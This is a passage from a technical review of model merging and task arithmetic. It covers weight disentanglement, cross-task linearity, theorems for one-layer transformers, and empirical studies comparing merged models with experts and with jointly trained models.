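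*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that disentanglement describes successful merging more than it explains it. The paper identifies a property of the model that is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal. On this account, orthogonality accompanies successful merging but is not its basic cause, although the paper reports that encouraging orthogonality during fine-tuning improves task arithmetic.

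A more disentangled model can also be less accurate. With a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet labels instead of on images paired with text, linearised fine-tuning raised the merged model's normalised accuracy (its accuracy relative to its experts) from 52.2% to 66.1%, but lowered its actual accuracy from 54.9% to 41.8% because the experts themselves were less accurate.

### From disentanglement to joint training

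Even perfect disentanglement does not make the plain average a substitute for joint training. The average keeps only 1/N of each task vector, so on task t the merged model behaves like the base model with only τt/N added. Under perfect disentanglement, adding the full task vectors would give each expert's outputs on its own task.

The joint model's outputs may still differ from the experts', and it can perform better or worse than they do. Khan and colleagues' joint model, for instance, outperformed the experts. One possible reason is that joint training can find features that are useful for several datasets, while nothing in separate training favors them.

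Consider a classifier that distinguishes two kinds of animal, labelled 1 and −1. The animal's shape s always equals the label. In the first dataset, the background a also equals the label, and a watermark b is random. In the second, the watermark equals the label and the background is random. The classifier computes ws s + wa a + wb b, starting with all three weights at zero, and the losses are

L1 = ½[(ws + wa − 1)² + wb²] and L2 = ½[(ws + wb − 1)² + wa²].

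The first expert relies equally on shape and background, with weights (½, ½, 0). The second relies equally on shape and watermark, with weights (½, 0, ½). Only shape works in both datasets, so joint training puts all the weight on it.

| Model | Weights (ws, wa, wb) | Loss on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Plain average | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.0625 |
| Best scaled sum (λ = 0.6) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.05 |
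| Jointly trained model | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

The classifier is exactly linear in its weights, but no value of λ gives the joint model. Stopping the experts from interfering with each other would not be enough either, because a merged model that preserved their outputs would also preserve their reliance on the wrong features. On new photographs where background and watermark are both random, each expert has a loss of 0.25 and the joint model has a loss of 0.

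Disentanglement does lead to the joint model when the network is linearised, the loss is squared error and the tangent kernel is zero between examples from different datasets. Training on one dataset then cannot improve or worsen outputs on another, so joint training transfers nothing between datasets. If all runs converge, the joint model is exactly the base model plus the sum of the task vectors.

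### Cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues examined the network's features, the values that each layer passes to the next. Write f⁽ˡ⁾(θ) for the features at layer l. Two experts satisfy cross-task linearity if, at every layer and for every a between 0 and 1,

f⁽ˡ⁾(aθ1 + (1 − a)θ2) ≈ a f⁽ˡ⁾(θ1) + (1 − a) f⁽ˡ⁾(θ2).

They tested this on several image networks and on T5 language models. The merged model's features had nearly the same direction and length as the average of the experts' features, even though the experts' features clearly differed from each other. *SyMerge* (2024) repeated the test on the outputs of CLIP's image encoder, pairing an expert on scene recognition with each of seven others, and found high similarity even at the midpoint between the paired experts.

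More pre-training strengthened the effect, as did greater similarity between the pre-training and fine-tuning data. Similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. For a single output, Zhou, Chen and colleagues bound the departure from linearity by about

½ a(1 − a) λmax ‖θ1 − θ2‖²,

where λmax limits the curvature of the output near the base model, and smaller higher-order terms are left out. Halving the distance between the experts divides this bound by four.

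Cross-task linearity is consistent with the failure of linearised CLIP models, because it concerns the line between two experts, while linearisation relies on the slope at the base model. A network with two parameters, x and y, and output (x + y)² shows the difference when the base model is at (0, 0) and the experts are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output is 1 everywhere on the line between the experts, so averaging their weights averages their outputs exactly. The slope at the base model is zero, so the linearised network predicts an output of 0 for both experts. Adding both task vectors to the base model gives an output of 4, although each one alone raises the output by only 1.

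If cross-task linearity holds at the output layer, the merged model acts like an ensemble that averages the experts' outputs. This can be a poor substitute for joint training when most of the experts cannot do the task. Suppose one of eight experts scores the right answer to a mathematics question 4 points above a wrong one, and the other seven score it 1 point below. The average margin is (4 − 7)/8, or about −0.4, so the merged model chooses the wrong answer.

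Zhou, Chen and colleagues also present weight disentanglement as roughly a consequence of cross-task linearity. Assuming that cross-task linearity extends from pairs of models to larger groups, they write the merged output as a sum of functions that each depend on one task vector. But these functions are scaled copies of the whole network's output, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they vanish on other tasks' inputs, as disentanglement requires.

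### Evidence from language models

Hidekel and Raviv tested how long the slope at the base model remains useful during fine-tuning. They added a fifth of one task's vector to another task's expert and predicted the change in the expert's outputs from a first-order expansion. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was 0.95 when they took the slope at the expert, but only 0.12 when they took it at the base model. Most of the change in the slope's direction occurred within the first few dozen fine-tuning steps, when the weights had moved about a fifth of their final distance. Results based on a fixed tangent kernel therefore apply to little of an ordinary CLIP fine-tuning run.

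The base model's slope was more informative for some language models trained with LoRA. For Pythia-1.4B, the cosine was 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for the slope at the expert. For the smaller RoBERTa-base, the base model's slope gave a cosine of only 0.11. These pilot tests covered few tasks, so they do not establish a trend with size. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear behaviour does not always appear by itself, and induces it with a penalty for moving away from the base weights.

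*Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (2025) measured the linearity of Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters after fine-tuning on mathematics, coding and translation. Their submodules were almost linear, while the complete models were clearly less so. Small departures from linearity can evidently build up as each module passes its output to the next.

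Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, asked whether departures from linearity cause bad merges. In merges of LoRA task vectors, mainly for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, cross-task linearity held with cosines of 0.93 to 0.98. The values were too uniformly high to distinguish good merges from bad ones. The error can also be sizeable even when the cosine is high. At a cosine of 0.95, the component of one vector perpendicular to the other is still 31% of the first vector's length.

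Zhu then isolated the part of the merged model's activations that the separate task vectors do not account for, which is

h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base),

where h is the activation with the given task vectors added. This is zero if the effects of the task vectors simply add up. Zhu subtracted it from the activations of merged models whose performance had collapsed. The smaller model's score on code did not change at all, and a 7-billion-parameter model recovered at most 4% of its loss. These merges would have failed even if the effects had added up perfectly, because the damage came from the changes that the task vectors made individually. The experiments used scaled sums of LoRA task vectors, so plain averages, which move the model less, may not collapse in the same way.

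## The one-layer transformer theorems and what they leave out

Linearised theory cannot fully explain ordinary fine-tuning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, keep the nonlinearity and simplify the network instead. They prove that adding task vectors works in a one-layer transformer, provided the tasks do not conflict and the coefficients are large enough. For unrelated tasks, each coefficient has to be about 1. A plain average of N experts uses coefficients of 1/N, so the theorems don't cover it, although the averaged model may still classify correctly.

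### The model and its data

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. Its attention layer replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes the result. In the model of Li and colleagues, the input X has P tokens x1, …, xP, all of length 1, and the output is a single number:

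f(X) = (1/P) Σl alᵀ ReLU(V Σs p(s, l) xs).

Here p(s, l) is the share of position l's attention that goes to token s. It is proportional to exp(xsᵀ W xl), so the matrix W determines which tokens attend to which. Each row of V belongs to one hidden unit and responds most to inputs in one direction. The output weights in al are set randomly to 1/√m or −1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. Training changes only W and V.

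The sign of the output f is the predicted label, and the true label y is 1 or −1. The hinge loss, max(1 − yf, 0), is zero when f has the same sign as y and an absolute value of at least 1.

Each task has a pattern μ, a vector of length 1. Every token is μ, −μ or one of M unrelated vectors at right angles to μ and to each other. A sequence's label is 1 if it contains more copies of μ than of −μ, and −1 if it contains fewer. For example, a sequence with four copies of μ, one of −μ and five unrelated tokens has the label 1, much as a review with four words of praise and one complaint is probably favourable.

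### Aligned, irrelevant and contradictory tasks

The correlation between two tasks is α = μ1 · μ2, which lies between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues call the tasks aligned if α is positive, irrelevant if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative. They study the merged model θ0 + τ1 + λτ2, in which λ multiplies only the second task vector.

Theorem 1 begins with the experts. With large enough batches, a small enough learning rate η and about 1/(ηδ²) training steps, where δ is the average share of tokens that match the label, each expert's loss is at most of order ε. The theorem then states that if α ≥ 0 and

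λ ≥ 1 − α + β,

the merged model's loss is at most of order ε on the second task and ε + λβ on the first. The number β is a small error that grows with ε√M. If α = 0.6, a λ just above 0.4 is enough. If the tasks are irrelevant, λ has to be at least 1 + β. (A remark in the paper gives 1 − β for this case, but the theorem and its proof both give 1 + β.) If the tasks are contradictory, no λ gives a low loss on both. A companion theorem on unlearning shows that a suitable negative λ can remove the second ability and keep the first when the tasks are irrelevant or contradictory.

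The conditions can be hard to meet. To keep β small, ε must be well below 1/√M, and the batch size must be at least of order (log M)/ε². With M = 768, reducing ε√M to 0.1 requires a batch of about 510,000 examples, times an unspecified constant.

### What fine-tuning changes

The proof follows W and V during training. Both start close to zero, so attention is almost uniform initially. By chance, some hidden units with positive output weights respond to μ, and some with negative output weights respond to −μ. Since μ is more common in examples with the label 1, the gradient moves the first group's rows of V towards μ and the second group's rows towards −μ. Unrelated tokens are equally common under both labels, so their effects mostly cancel.

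Meanwhile, W changes so that copies of the label's pattern attend to each other, which gives the MLP a clearer signal. The attention score between two copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but attention depends on the exponential of the score, so the copies still come to direct almost all their attention to each other. Once the outputs reach about 1, the hinge loss and its gradient are zero.

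An expert's V therefore has some large rows that point along μ or −μ, and its other rows are much smaller. The expert's changes to W and V are each close to rank one, so the product of one column and one row approximates each change well. Li and colleagues prove that replacing the changes with such products, or removing the small rows, barely affects the guarantees.

The threshold for λ follows from how far each expert's rows point along the other task's pattern. Leaving out the small errors, the merged model's outputs for examples with the label 1 are

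1 + λα on task 1 and λ + α on task 2.

The second output reaches 1 when λ = 1 − α. If α is negative, this requires a λ above 1, which lowers the first output. For example, with α = −0.5 and λ = 1.5, the outputs are 0.25 and 1. The attention scores depend on α² instead of α, because two copies of −μ attend to each other as strongly as two copies of μ. The conflict between contradictory tasks therefore comes from the MLP rather than from attention.

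### Adding task vectors for a new task

Theorem 3 concerns a target task on which no expert has trained. The experts' patterns are at right angles to each other, and γi is the correlation between the target's pattern and expert i's. The target's pattern may also have a part that no expert has seen. The merged model θ0 + Σ λiτi has a loss of order ε on the target if at least one γi is not zero and, for some c between 0 and 1,

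Σ λiγi ≥ 1 + c, Σ λiγi² ≥ 1 + c, and |λi|β ≤ c for every i.

The first condition makes the MLP's output large enough. The second makes copies of the target's pattern attend to each other, and the third limits the errors that each task vector adds. With two experts and γ1 = γ2 = 0.6, equal coefficients must be at least 0.83(1 + c) to meet the first condition and 1.39(1 + c) to meet the second, so each task vector must be enlarged by about 40%.

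The method cannot work for a target that has the same negative correlation with every expert. Subtracting the task vectors would point the rows of V in the right direction, but it would also make copies of the target's pattern attend less to each other.

### The Colored-MNIST test

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on ViT-Small/16, an image transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. The images were handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. In the first dataset, 95% of odd digits and 5% of even digits were red, so colour was a useful clue. The second dataset had one of three colourings:

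- In the irrelevant case, half of the odd digits and half of the even digits were red.
- In the aligned case, 90% of odd digits and 10% of even digits were red.
- In the contradictory case, 5% of odd digits and 95% of even digits were red.

They estimated α as the average cosine similarity between the two experts' outputs, after subtracting each expert's mean output. This gave 0.164, 0.891 and −0.849 respectively. They then tried values of λ from −1 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and reported the one with the highest total test accuracy. Accuracies are in percent, with the gap to the task's own expert in brackets.

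| Relation | Best λ | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.4 | 91.83 (−3.06) | 88.40 (−5.65) |
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.62 (0.00) | 92.46 (−3.23) |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.54 (−16.70) | 62.52 (−33.72) |

The results fit the theorem fairly well. The threshold 1 − α is 0.84 for the irrelevant pair and 0.11 for the aligned pair, and the best λ is above it in both cases. No λ worked well for the contradictory pair.

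However, merging contributed little to the aligned result. With λ = 0, which is just the first expert, accuracy was already 95.20% on task 1 and 90.51% on task 2, so adding the second task vector raised task 2 accuracy by only about 2 points. The paper also lists the λ = 0 model as 0.42 points below the first expert, although the two should be identical. Differences of that size in the table are therefore probably noise.

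In a test of Theorem 3, 90% of the target's odd digits were red, compared with 85% for one expert and 5% for the other. The best coefficients, 1.2 and −0.6, gave 91.74% accuracy on the target. The two experts scored 88.10% and 45.06% on their own, and a model fine-tuned on the target scored 92.21%.

These coefficients do not meet the theorem's conditions as stated. With the estimated correlations of 0.792 and −0.637, the second sum is about 0.51, half the required 1 + c. Li and colleagues set c to 0.02 and replaced 1 + c with 0.2 + c, because a real classifier may need a smaller margin than the hinge loss requires. With this change, the conditions matched the region of good accuracy. The experiment supports the general shape of the region, but the threshold did not come from the theory.

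### Why averaging can preserve accuracy while the loss rises

No weighted average can meet the first condition of Theorem 3. Since no γi exceeds 1 and the mixture weights sum to one, Σ wiγi is at most 1, which is below 1 + c. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an average that fails them may still perform well.

When two tasks are irrelevant to each other, averaging their experts halves each expert's rows of V, and each expert adds almost nothing on the other task's tokens. If attention stays concentrated, outputs of 1 and −1 become about 0.5 and −0.5. Every prediction keeps its sign, so accuracy does not change, but the hinge loss rises from 0 to about 0.5. With N irrelevant tasks, the outputs shrink to about ±1/N and the loss rises to about 1 − 1/N. Accuracy still does not change as long as the errors from the other experts are smaller than 1/N.

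A plain average of up to four irrelevant experts would meet the relaxed threshold of 0.22 from the Colored-MNIST test, because 1/4 is above 0.22 and 1/5 is below it. Even an average of two would not meet the original threshold.

Attention shrinks the output further because averaging also divides the attention scores. Suppose a fifth of the tokens carry the label's pattern, and an expert gives each of them 1,000 times as much attention as an unrelated token. Together they receive 99.6% of the attention from a matching position. Averaging two experts halves the score, so the ratio falls to √1,000, or about 32, and the share falls to 89%. With eight experts, the ratio is 2.4 and the share is 37%. The output from a matching position is then about 5% of the expert's, compared with 12.5% from the factor of 1/8 alone.

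Lower outputs matter more for a model that generates text. If one word's score is 4 points above another's, the model samples it e⁴, or about 55, times as often. If averaging halves the difference, the ratio falls to about 7, so the model samples the worse word more often. A benchmark that counts only the top answer would not detect this change, because the higher-scoring word still ranks first.

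The theorems support using the full sum of task vectors for unrelated tasks, but that sum did badly in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. The hinge loss does not capture one drawback of large coefficients, overconfidence, because an output of 3 is no worse than an output of 1. Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence whenever the model's preferred word is wrong.

### Contradictory tasks and joint training

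The theorems bound the merged model's loss on each task but do not directly compare it with a jointly trained model's loss. Because hinge loss cannot be negative, though, joint training can beat the merged model on either task by at most the theorems' error term, of order ε + λβ, when their conditions hold. The theorems do not imply that the two models' weights are close. They also do not help rank mixtures, because they give only upper bounds on the loss.

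However, joint training can succeed on tasks that the paper calls contradictory. If both task vectors have the same coefficient k, the output on each task is k(1 + α), apart from small errors, and reaches 1 when k = 1/(1 + α). Theorem 1 does not cover this solution because it fixes the first coefficient at 1. The table shows the leading terms for two tasks.

| α | Output of the plain average | Hinge loss of the plain average | Equal coefficient needed for an output of 1 |
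|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | None |

The tasks are incompatible only when their patterns are exactly opposite. For any other α, rows of V along μ1 + μ2 respond correctly to both patterns, and joint fine-tuning could learn such rows directly. Merging is less robust because large coefficients also multiply the errors.

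The Colored-MNIST results indirectly include such a joint model. When the two contradictory datasets are mixed equally, half of the odd digits and half of the even digits are red, because 95% and 5% average to 50%. The second dataset in the irrelevant case has the same colouring, so its expert is in effect a model trained on both contradictory datasets. By the figures in the first table, that expert's accuracy was 94.05%, 23 points above the merged model's average of 71.03% for the contradictory pair. A joint run on all the pooled images would have twice as much data, but that would hardly narrow the gap.

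Colour does not help predict the label in the mixture, so joint training has to rely on the shapes of the digits. The separate experts can rely on colour, but with opposite rules, much as in the earlier example of animals with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. A single correlation α between the experts' outputs is not enough to tell whether the datasets also share a feature that would work for both.

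In *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) give little attention to contradictory tasks because they consider them rare among naturally occurring tasks. Exactly opposite tasks may be rare, but milder disagreements, such as different preferred formats for the same kind of answer, are a more plausible source of conflict in large models.

### Simplifications in the one-layer model

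One major omission is pre-training. The theorem's base model has random weights close to zero, so each expert is effectively trained from scratch. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained real image transformers from scratch, task arithmetic failed, so the theorem cannot explain what pre-training contributes to merging. Task arithmetic may work without pre-training in the theorem only because the data is very simple.

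The model also treats W and V as single matrices. In a real transformer, W is the product of two separately trained matrices, which produce the "keys" and "queries" of attention, and V is also a product. Merging real transformers adds or averages these factors separately, which creates the same kind of cross terms as averaging LoRA factors. The theorem covers merging the products directly, which creates no such terms.

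Using only one head in one layer is also a serious restriction. A head is one set of attention weights, and large transformers have many in each layer. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) gives a simplest example in which one head finds the largest value in a sequence and another finds the smallest. With too few heads, a single head has to encode several roles. Two experts could therefore assign different roles to the same head, and a model with one pattern per task cannot represent that conflict.

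Depth changes what a network can compute efficiently. *InfoFlow* (2026) constructs a function that is hard for a one-layer transformer but easy for a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. In a deeper network, an error in one layer also changes the inputs to the next.

Li and colleagues extend their results to 2ᶜ classes by running c copies of the binary model in parallel, each producing one binary output. This multiplies the required steps and samples by about c². But the copies share no parameters, so classes never compete for the same hidden units the way they do in an ordinary classifier.

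The proof also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, averaging and joint training are no longer equal even after one step. The data are far simpler than text, because a label depends only on how often one pattern occurs, not on token order or combinations of tokens.

Li and colleagues respond that their predictions hold in practical models. Their ViT is a full-size network with many layers and heads, and task correlation affected it much as predicted. They also fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, jointly on the first two *Harry Potter* books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted the task vector of an expert trained only on the first *Harry Potter* book. The model's overlap with the original text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for its sequel and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3-small, it fell by 56%, 52% and 21%.

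This is good evidence that related tasks affect each other more in real language models, but it comes from subtraction. Li and colleagues did not add or average experts for the three books, though they had already trained the joint model needed for a comparison. Their slides on the paper list more complex models as future work.

### Theory for deeper networks

*Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025), a later study of merged models on unfamiliar data, keeps the same simplifications, using a one-layer, single-head transformer and the hinge loss. Other theories cover deeper networks but require different assumptions.

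Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, study fully connected networks trained with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. If the inputs of two tasks are nearly at right angles, each network's weights respond mainly to its own inputs. Adding the two networks' weights then preserves both abilities. For a network with one trained hidden layer, adding a second network changes the output on the first task by at most

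‖W0x‖(1 − ηρ)ᵗ + (κ/ρ)[1 − (1 − ηρ)ᵗ].

Here W0 is the second network's starting weight matrix, ρ the strength of the weight decay, t the number of steps and κ the largest overlap between inputs from different tasks. Weight decay shrinks the first term, which comes from the random starting weights. In the main experiments, with η = 1, ρ = 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, this term falls to about 0.005% of its initial size. The second term is then about 10,000κ. Even an overlap of 0.001 would allow a change of 10, so the guarantee is useful only when inputs from different tasks are almost exactly at right angles.

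Similar theorems cover deep linear networks and deep ReLU networks. The ReLU theorem requires inputs at exact right angles, converged training and some technical conditions. The sum then gives the same values as the original network at every layer. In experiments with three weight matrices, the sum worked well on inputs at right angles but badly on overlapping ones.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also note that averages often do badly in this setting, and depth helps to explain why. Halving all the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms divides its output by 2³ = 8. Averaging two such experts whose inputs are at right angles to each other therefore leaves an eighth of each expert's output, compared with half when only one layer changes. The signs are still correct, but cutting a correct output from 4 to 0.5 raises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)), from 0.018 to 0.474.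 Averaging should harm fine-tuned transformers less, because it shrinks only the changes from fine-tuning and not the base model's weights.

The theorem by Zeng and colleagues applies to any architecture and does cover averages, since its coefficients are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose that no task vector has a squared length above C, that no two have a cosine larger in size than r, and that the curvature near each expert is at most H. If the experts have converged, the merged model's loss on any task exceeds that task's expert's by at most

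HC(1 + r).

This does not show that averaging helps. The base model's squared distance from each expert is also at most C, so under the same assumptions its excess loss is at most HC/2, which is less than half the merged model's bound when r is positive.

A more careful calculation gives a tighter limit. If N task vectors have squared length C and are at right angles, their plain average is at a squared distance of C(1 − 1/N) from each expert, which limits its excess loss to HC(1 − 1/N)/2. For two experts, this is half of the base model's limit, but for eight it is only an eighth lower, because the average of many unrelated experts is almost as far from each expert as the base model is.

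Two 2026 papers break the damage from merging into parts. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* bounds the damage with separate terms for incomplete convergence, curvature and higher-order effects. Incomplete convergence matters most when the weights have moved very little, and higher-order effects matter most when they have moved a long way. The bound is exact for quadratic losses. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* bounds the total damage by a sum of errors from individual layers. It measures each layer's error by replacing only that layer's weights with the merged ones. This makes deep networks easier to analyse, but the optimisation ignores interactions between layers because it treats each one independently.

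*Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) addresses the comparison that Li and colleagues omit. It derives a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of upper limit on a model's error on new data, with a term for the discrepancy between merging and joint training. A small discrepancy would help guarantee a good merged model, but merging could still work when the discrepancy is large, because the actual error can be lower than the bound.

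## What makes merged models fall short of joint training, or beat it

Most studies of why merges fail, like the original task arithmetic experiments, compare merged models with their experts and don't train a joint model. A merged model that scores 15 points below an expert on a task could still outperform a jointly trained model. These studies can identify what damages a merge, but not whether joint training would have avoided the damage.

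### Long expert training

Better experts do not always make a better merged model. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on the eight image tasks from the original task arithmetic experiments, and T5-Base on seven language tasks. They stopped training at different points between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged experts trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the merged image models' mean accuracy in percent.

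| Fine-tuning | Merging method | Best accuracy | Steps at the best | Accuracy at 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Plain average | 65.9 | 2,048 | 65.9 |
| Full | Task arithmetic | 72.7 | 256 | 69.8 |
| Full | TIES | 75.8 | 256 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | Plain average | 65.4 | 128 | 60.3 |
| LoRA | Task arithmetic | 67.0 | 128 | 61.1 |
| LoRA | TIES | 66.9 | 128 | 50.7 |

Over the same period, the fully fine-tuned experts improved from 88.4% at 256 steps to 90.0% at 2,048. Only the plain average of these experts did not get worse with longer training. The results for T5 were similar. The plain average stayed at about 65% between 1,024 and 2,048 steps, while task arithmetic fell from 73.7% at 256 steps to 70.1% at 2,048. This may be because a plain average of eight experts keeps only an eighth of each expert's change, and longer training offsets some of this dilution by making the changes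 larger. Task arithmetic would gain less from larger changes because it can already use a larger λ.

Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorisation. They scored the difficulty of each training image by how wrong a model's predictions were after 32 steps. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the total loss. They also trained 40 models per dataset, leaving out different images each time, to measure how much training on an image raised a model's confidence in the right answer for it. For hard images, the increase was 0.21 at 256 steps and 0.45 at 2,048, while for easy ones it never exceeded 0.01. What the experts lost in merging was mostly knowledge of hard images, with the hardest 30% making up more than half of the images that an expert classified correctly and the merged model did not.

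Leaving the hardest images out of training made the merged models worse. The experts evidently learn something useful from them, so memorisation is not entirely harmful. Early stopping helped task arithmetic and TIES. When each T5 expert had its own stopping point, task arithmetic reached 75.0%, but the plain average fell to 63.4%.

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested how the length of fine-tuning affects merging. They used QLoRA to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual data and safety. They saved each expert at several points, from a quarter of to five times the number of steps that gave its lowest validation loss. Plain averaging worked best with experts trained for a quarter to three quarters of that number. At five times the number, accuracy was 14 to 23 points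 lower on average. TIES did best with experts trained well past their lowest validation loss, gaining 2.5 to 8.7 points.

The two studies therefore disagree about TIES. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that they used a higher LoRA rank (16 instead of 8), which allows more complex weight changes, and that Horoi and colleagues found smaller losses at higher ranks. But a higher rank does not explain why longer training should produce a gain. TIES lost accuracy even with full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit. The studies also differ in model type, model size, numerical precision and learning-rate schedule, so the cause remains unclear.

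Kozodoi and colleagues say both studies find that averaging works best with undertrained experts, but in the earlier study this is true of the LoRA experts and not of the fully fine-tuned ones. The two studies also measure overtraining differently. Horoi and colleagues use the number of training steps, and many of their merges got worse while the experts were still gaining accuracy. The Qwen study measures from the point of lowest validation loss, after which a model's accuracy can keep rising.

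Neither study's main experiments include a jointly trained model. The second-order gap between merged and joint weights grows with the number of steps, which is consistent with averaging being a worse substitute in longer runs. But a joint model trained for five times its best length might get worse too.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning

The training method also affects how well experts merge. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, using either supervised examples or reinforcement learning, then merged the experts in pairs. Plain averaging reduced the mean score by 17% for the experts trained with reinforcement learning, from 72.2 to 60.1, and by 26% for the supervised experts. The paper reports the supervised drop as 22% because it gives the average of the five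 expert scores as 61.5, when its own task scores average 65.1. With TIES, the drop was 7% for reinforcement learning and, using the corrected average, 23% for supervised training.

Reinforcement learning changed the weights much less than supervised training did. On mathematics, the total change had a length of 0.78, compared with 6.5. But the size of the change alone does not explain the difference in merging. Ren and colleagues found that moving the supervised experts in a random direction hardly changed their performance, while moving them the same distance towards another expert did much more damage.

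The losses also depended heavily on the task. Even with reinforcement learning, plain averaging cut the puzzle score by 56% relative to the experts, but it cut the other four scores by only 2% to 6%. Because these comparisons are with the experts, they do not show that merging experts trained with reinforcement learning matches joint training. In *To Mix or To Merge*, which also used reinforcement learning, the plain average fell well short of the joint model.

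### The number of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, argue that the benefit of adding experts must eventually run out. (This work is unrelated to MergeMix.) They treat each expert's LoRA changes as random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and assume that the changes of any two experts have correlation ρ. An equally weighted average of n experts then has variance

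σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

which approaches ρσ² as n grows. They conclude that performance levels off as well.

The formula describes how much a plain average shrinks the weight changes, not how well the merged model performs. If the experts are unrelated, ρ is zero and the variance of the average approaches zero as more are added, so the merged model approaches the base model. With eight unrelated experts, the merged change is about 35% (1/√8) as long as one expert's. A larger λ would offset this shrinkage.

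They also derive that if each expert must reduce the variance by at least v, the number of experts n can be at most σ²(1 − ρ)/v. This limit is valid but loose. Adding the nth expert reduces the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/(n(n − 1)), so the exact condition is n(n − 1) ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/v. If σ²(1 − ρ)/v is 100, the paper's limit is 100 experts and the exact limit is 10.

A second argument concerns what Wang and colleagues call the effective parameter space. They consider all the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and measure the size of this set by its Gaussian width, which is roughly its extent averaged over random directions. If each expert adds one direction and hi is the curvature of the loss in direction i, the width for M experts is about

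√(2ε Σ 1/hi).

The theorem does not prove that returns diminish in the case the paper describes. The paper concludes that each new expert adds less width than the previous one because the square root function is concave, but this only follows if the terms 1/hi do not grow. The paper also says that later experts add directions with lower curvature, which makes the terms larger. For example, curvatures of 1, 1/3 and 1/5 give sums of 1, 4 and 9. The widths are proportional to the square roots of these sums, so they are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, and every expert adds the same amount.

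The experiments show a plateau. Wang and colleagues merged 2 to 10 LoRA experts with GENOME and Model Swarms, two methods that search for good combinations of models. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Experts | GENOME | Model Swarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
| 6 | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
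| 10 | 42.4 | 42.6 |

Going from two to four experts added 2 points or more. Adding more experts after that changed the average scores by about half a point, while scores on individual benchmarks varied by up to 2.1 points between random seeds. This is good evidence that extra experts stopped helping, but little evidence that they caused harm. Unlike a plain average, the search methods can also give a poor expert little influence.

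A merge of related experts can outperform a single expert. In a test with Gemma-2-2B, a merge of physics, chemistry and biology experts scored 59.1 at writing titles for chemistry texts, while a single-domain expert scored 49.2. Adding finance and medicine experts lowered the merged model's score only to 58.4. These comparisons do not show how the extra datasets would affect a jointly trained model.

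### Combinations of tasks that collapse

Merging sometimes ruins performance on a few tasks and leaves the rest almost intact. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) call this merging collapse in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They fine-tuned eight language models from the T5, Llama and Qwen families separately on each of eight GLUE tasks, then merged each model's eight experts with five methods. Plain averaging lowered accuracy by 14% to 29% relative to the experts, depending on the model.

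The losses varied widely across tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, averaging reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 94.5% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and from 78.9% to 19.7% on WNLI, which tests what pronouns refer to. WNLI has two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The merged model was evidently giving systematically wrong or unusable answers, not just forgetting what the expert had learned.

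Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight public LoRA experts for Mistral-7B. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score, and in only one group did every task stay within 10%. They conclude that the tasks matter much more than the merging method. In their statistical test, task had a very strong effect (p below 10⁻³⁵ on GLUE) and method had no significant effect (p = 0.575). But the method can still matter. With Llama-3.1-8B, plain averaging lost 22%, while DARE, which randomly drops some of the changes and enlarges the rest, lost 66%.

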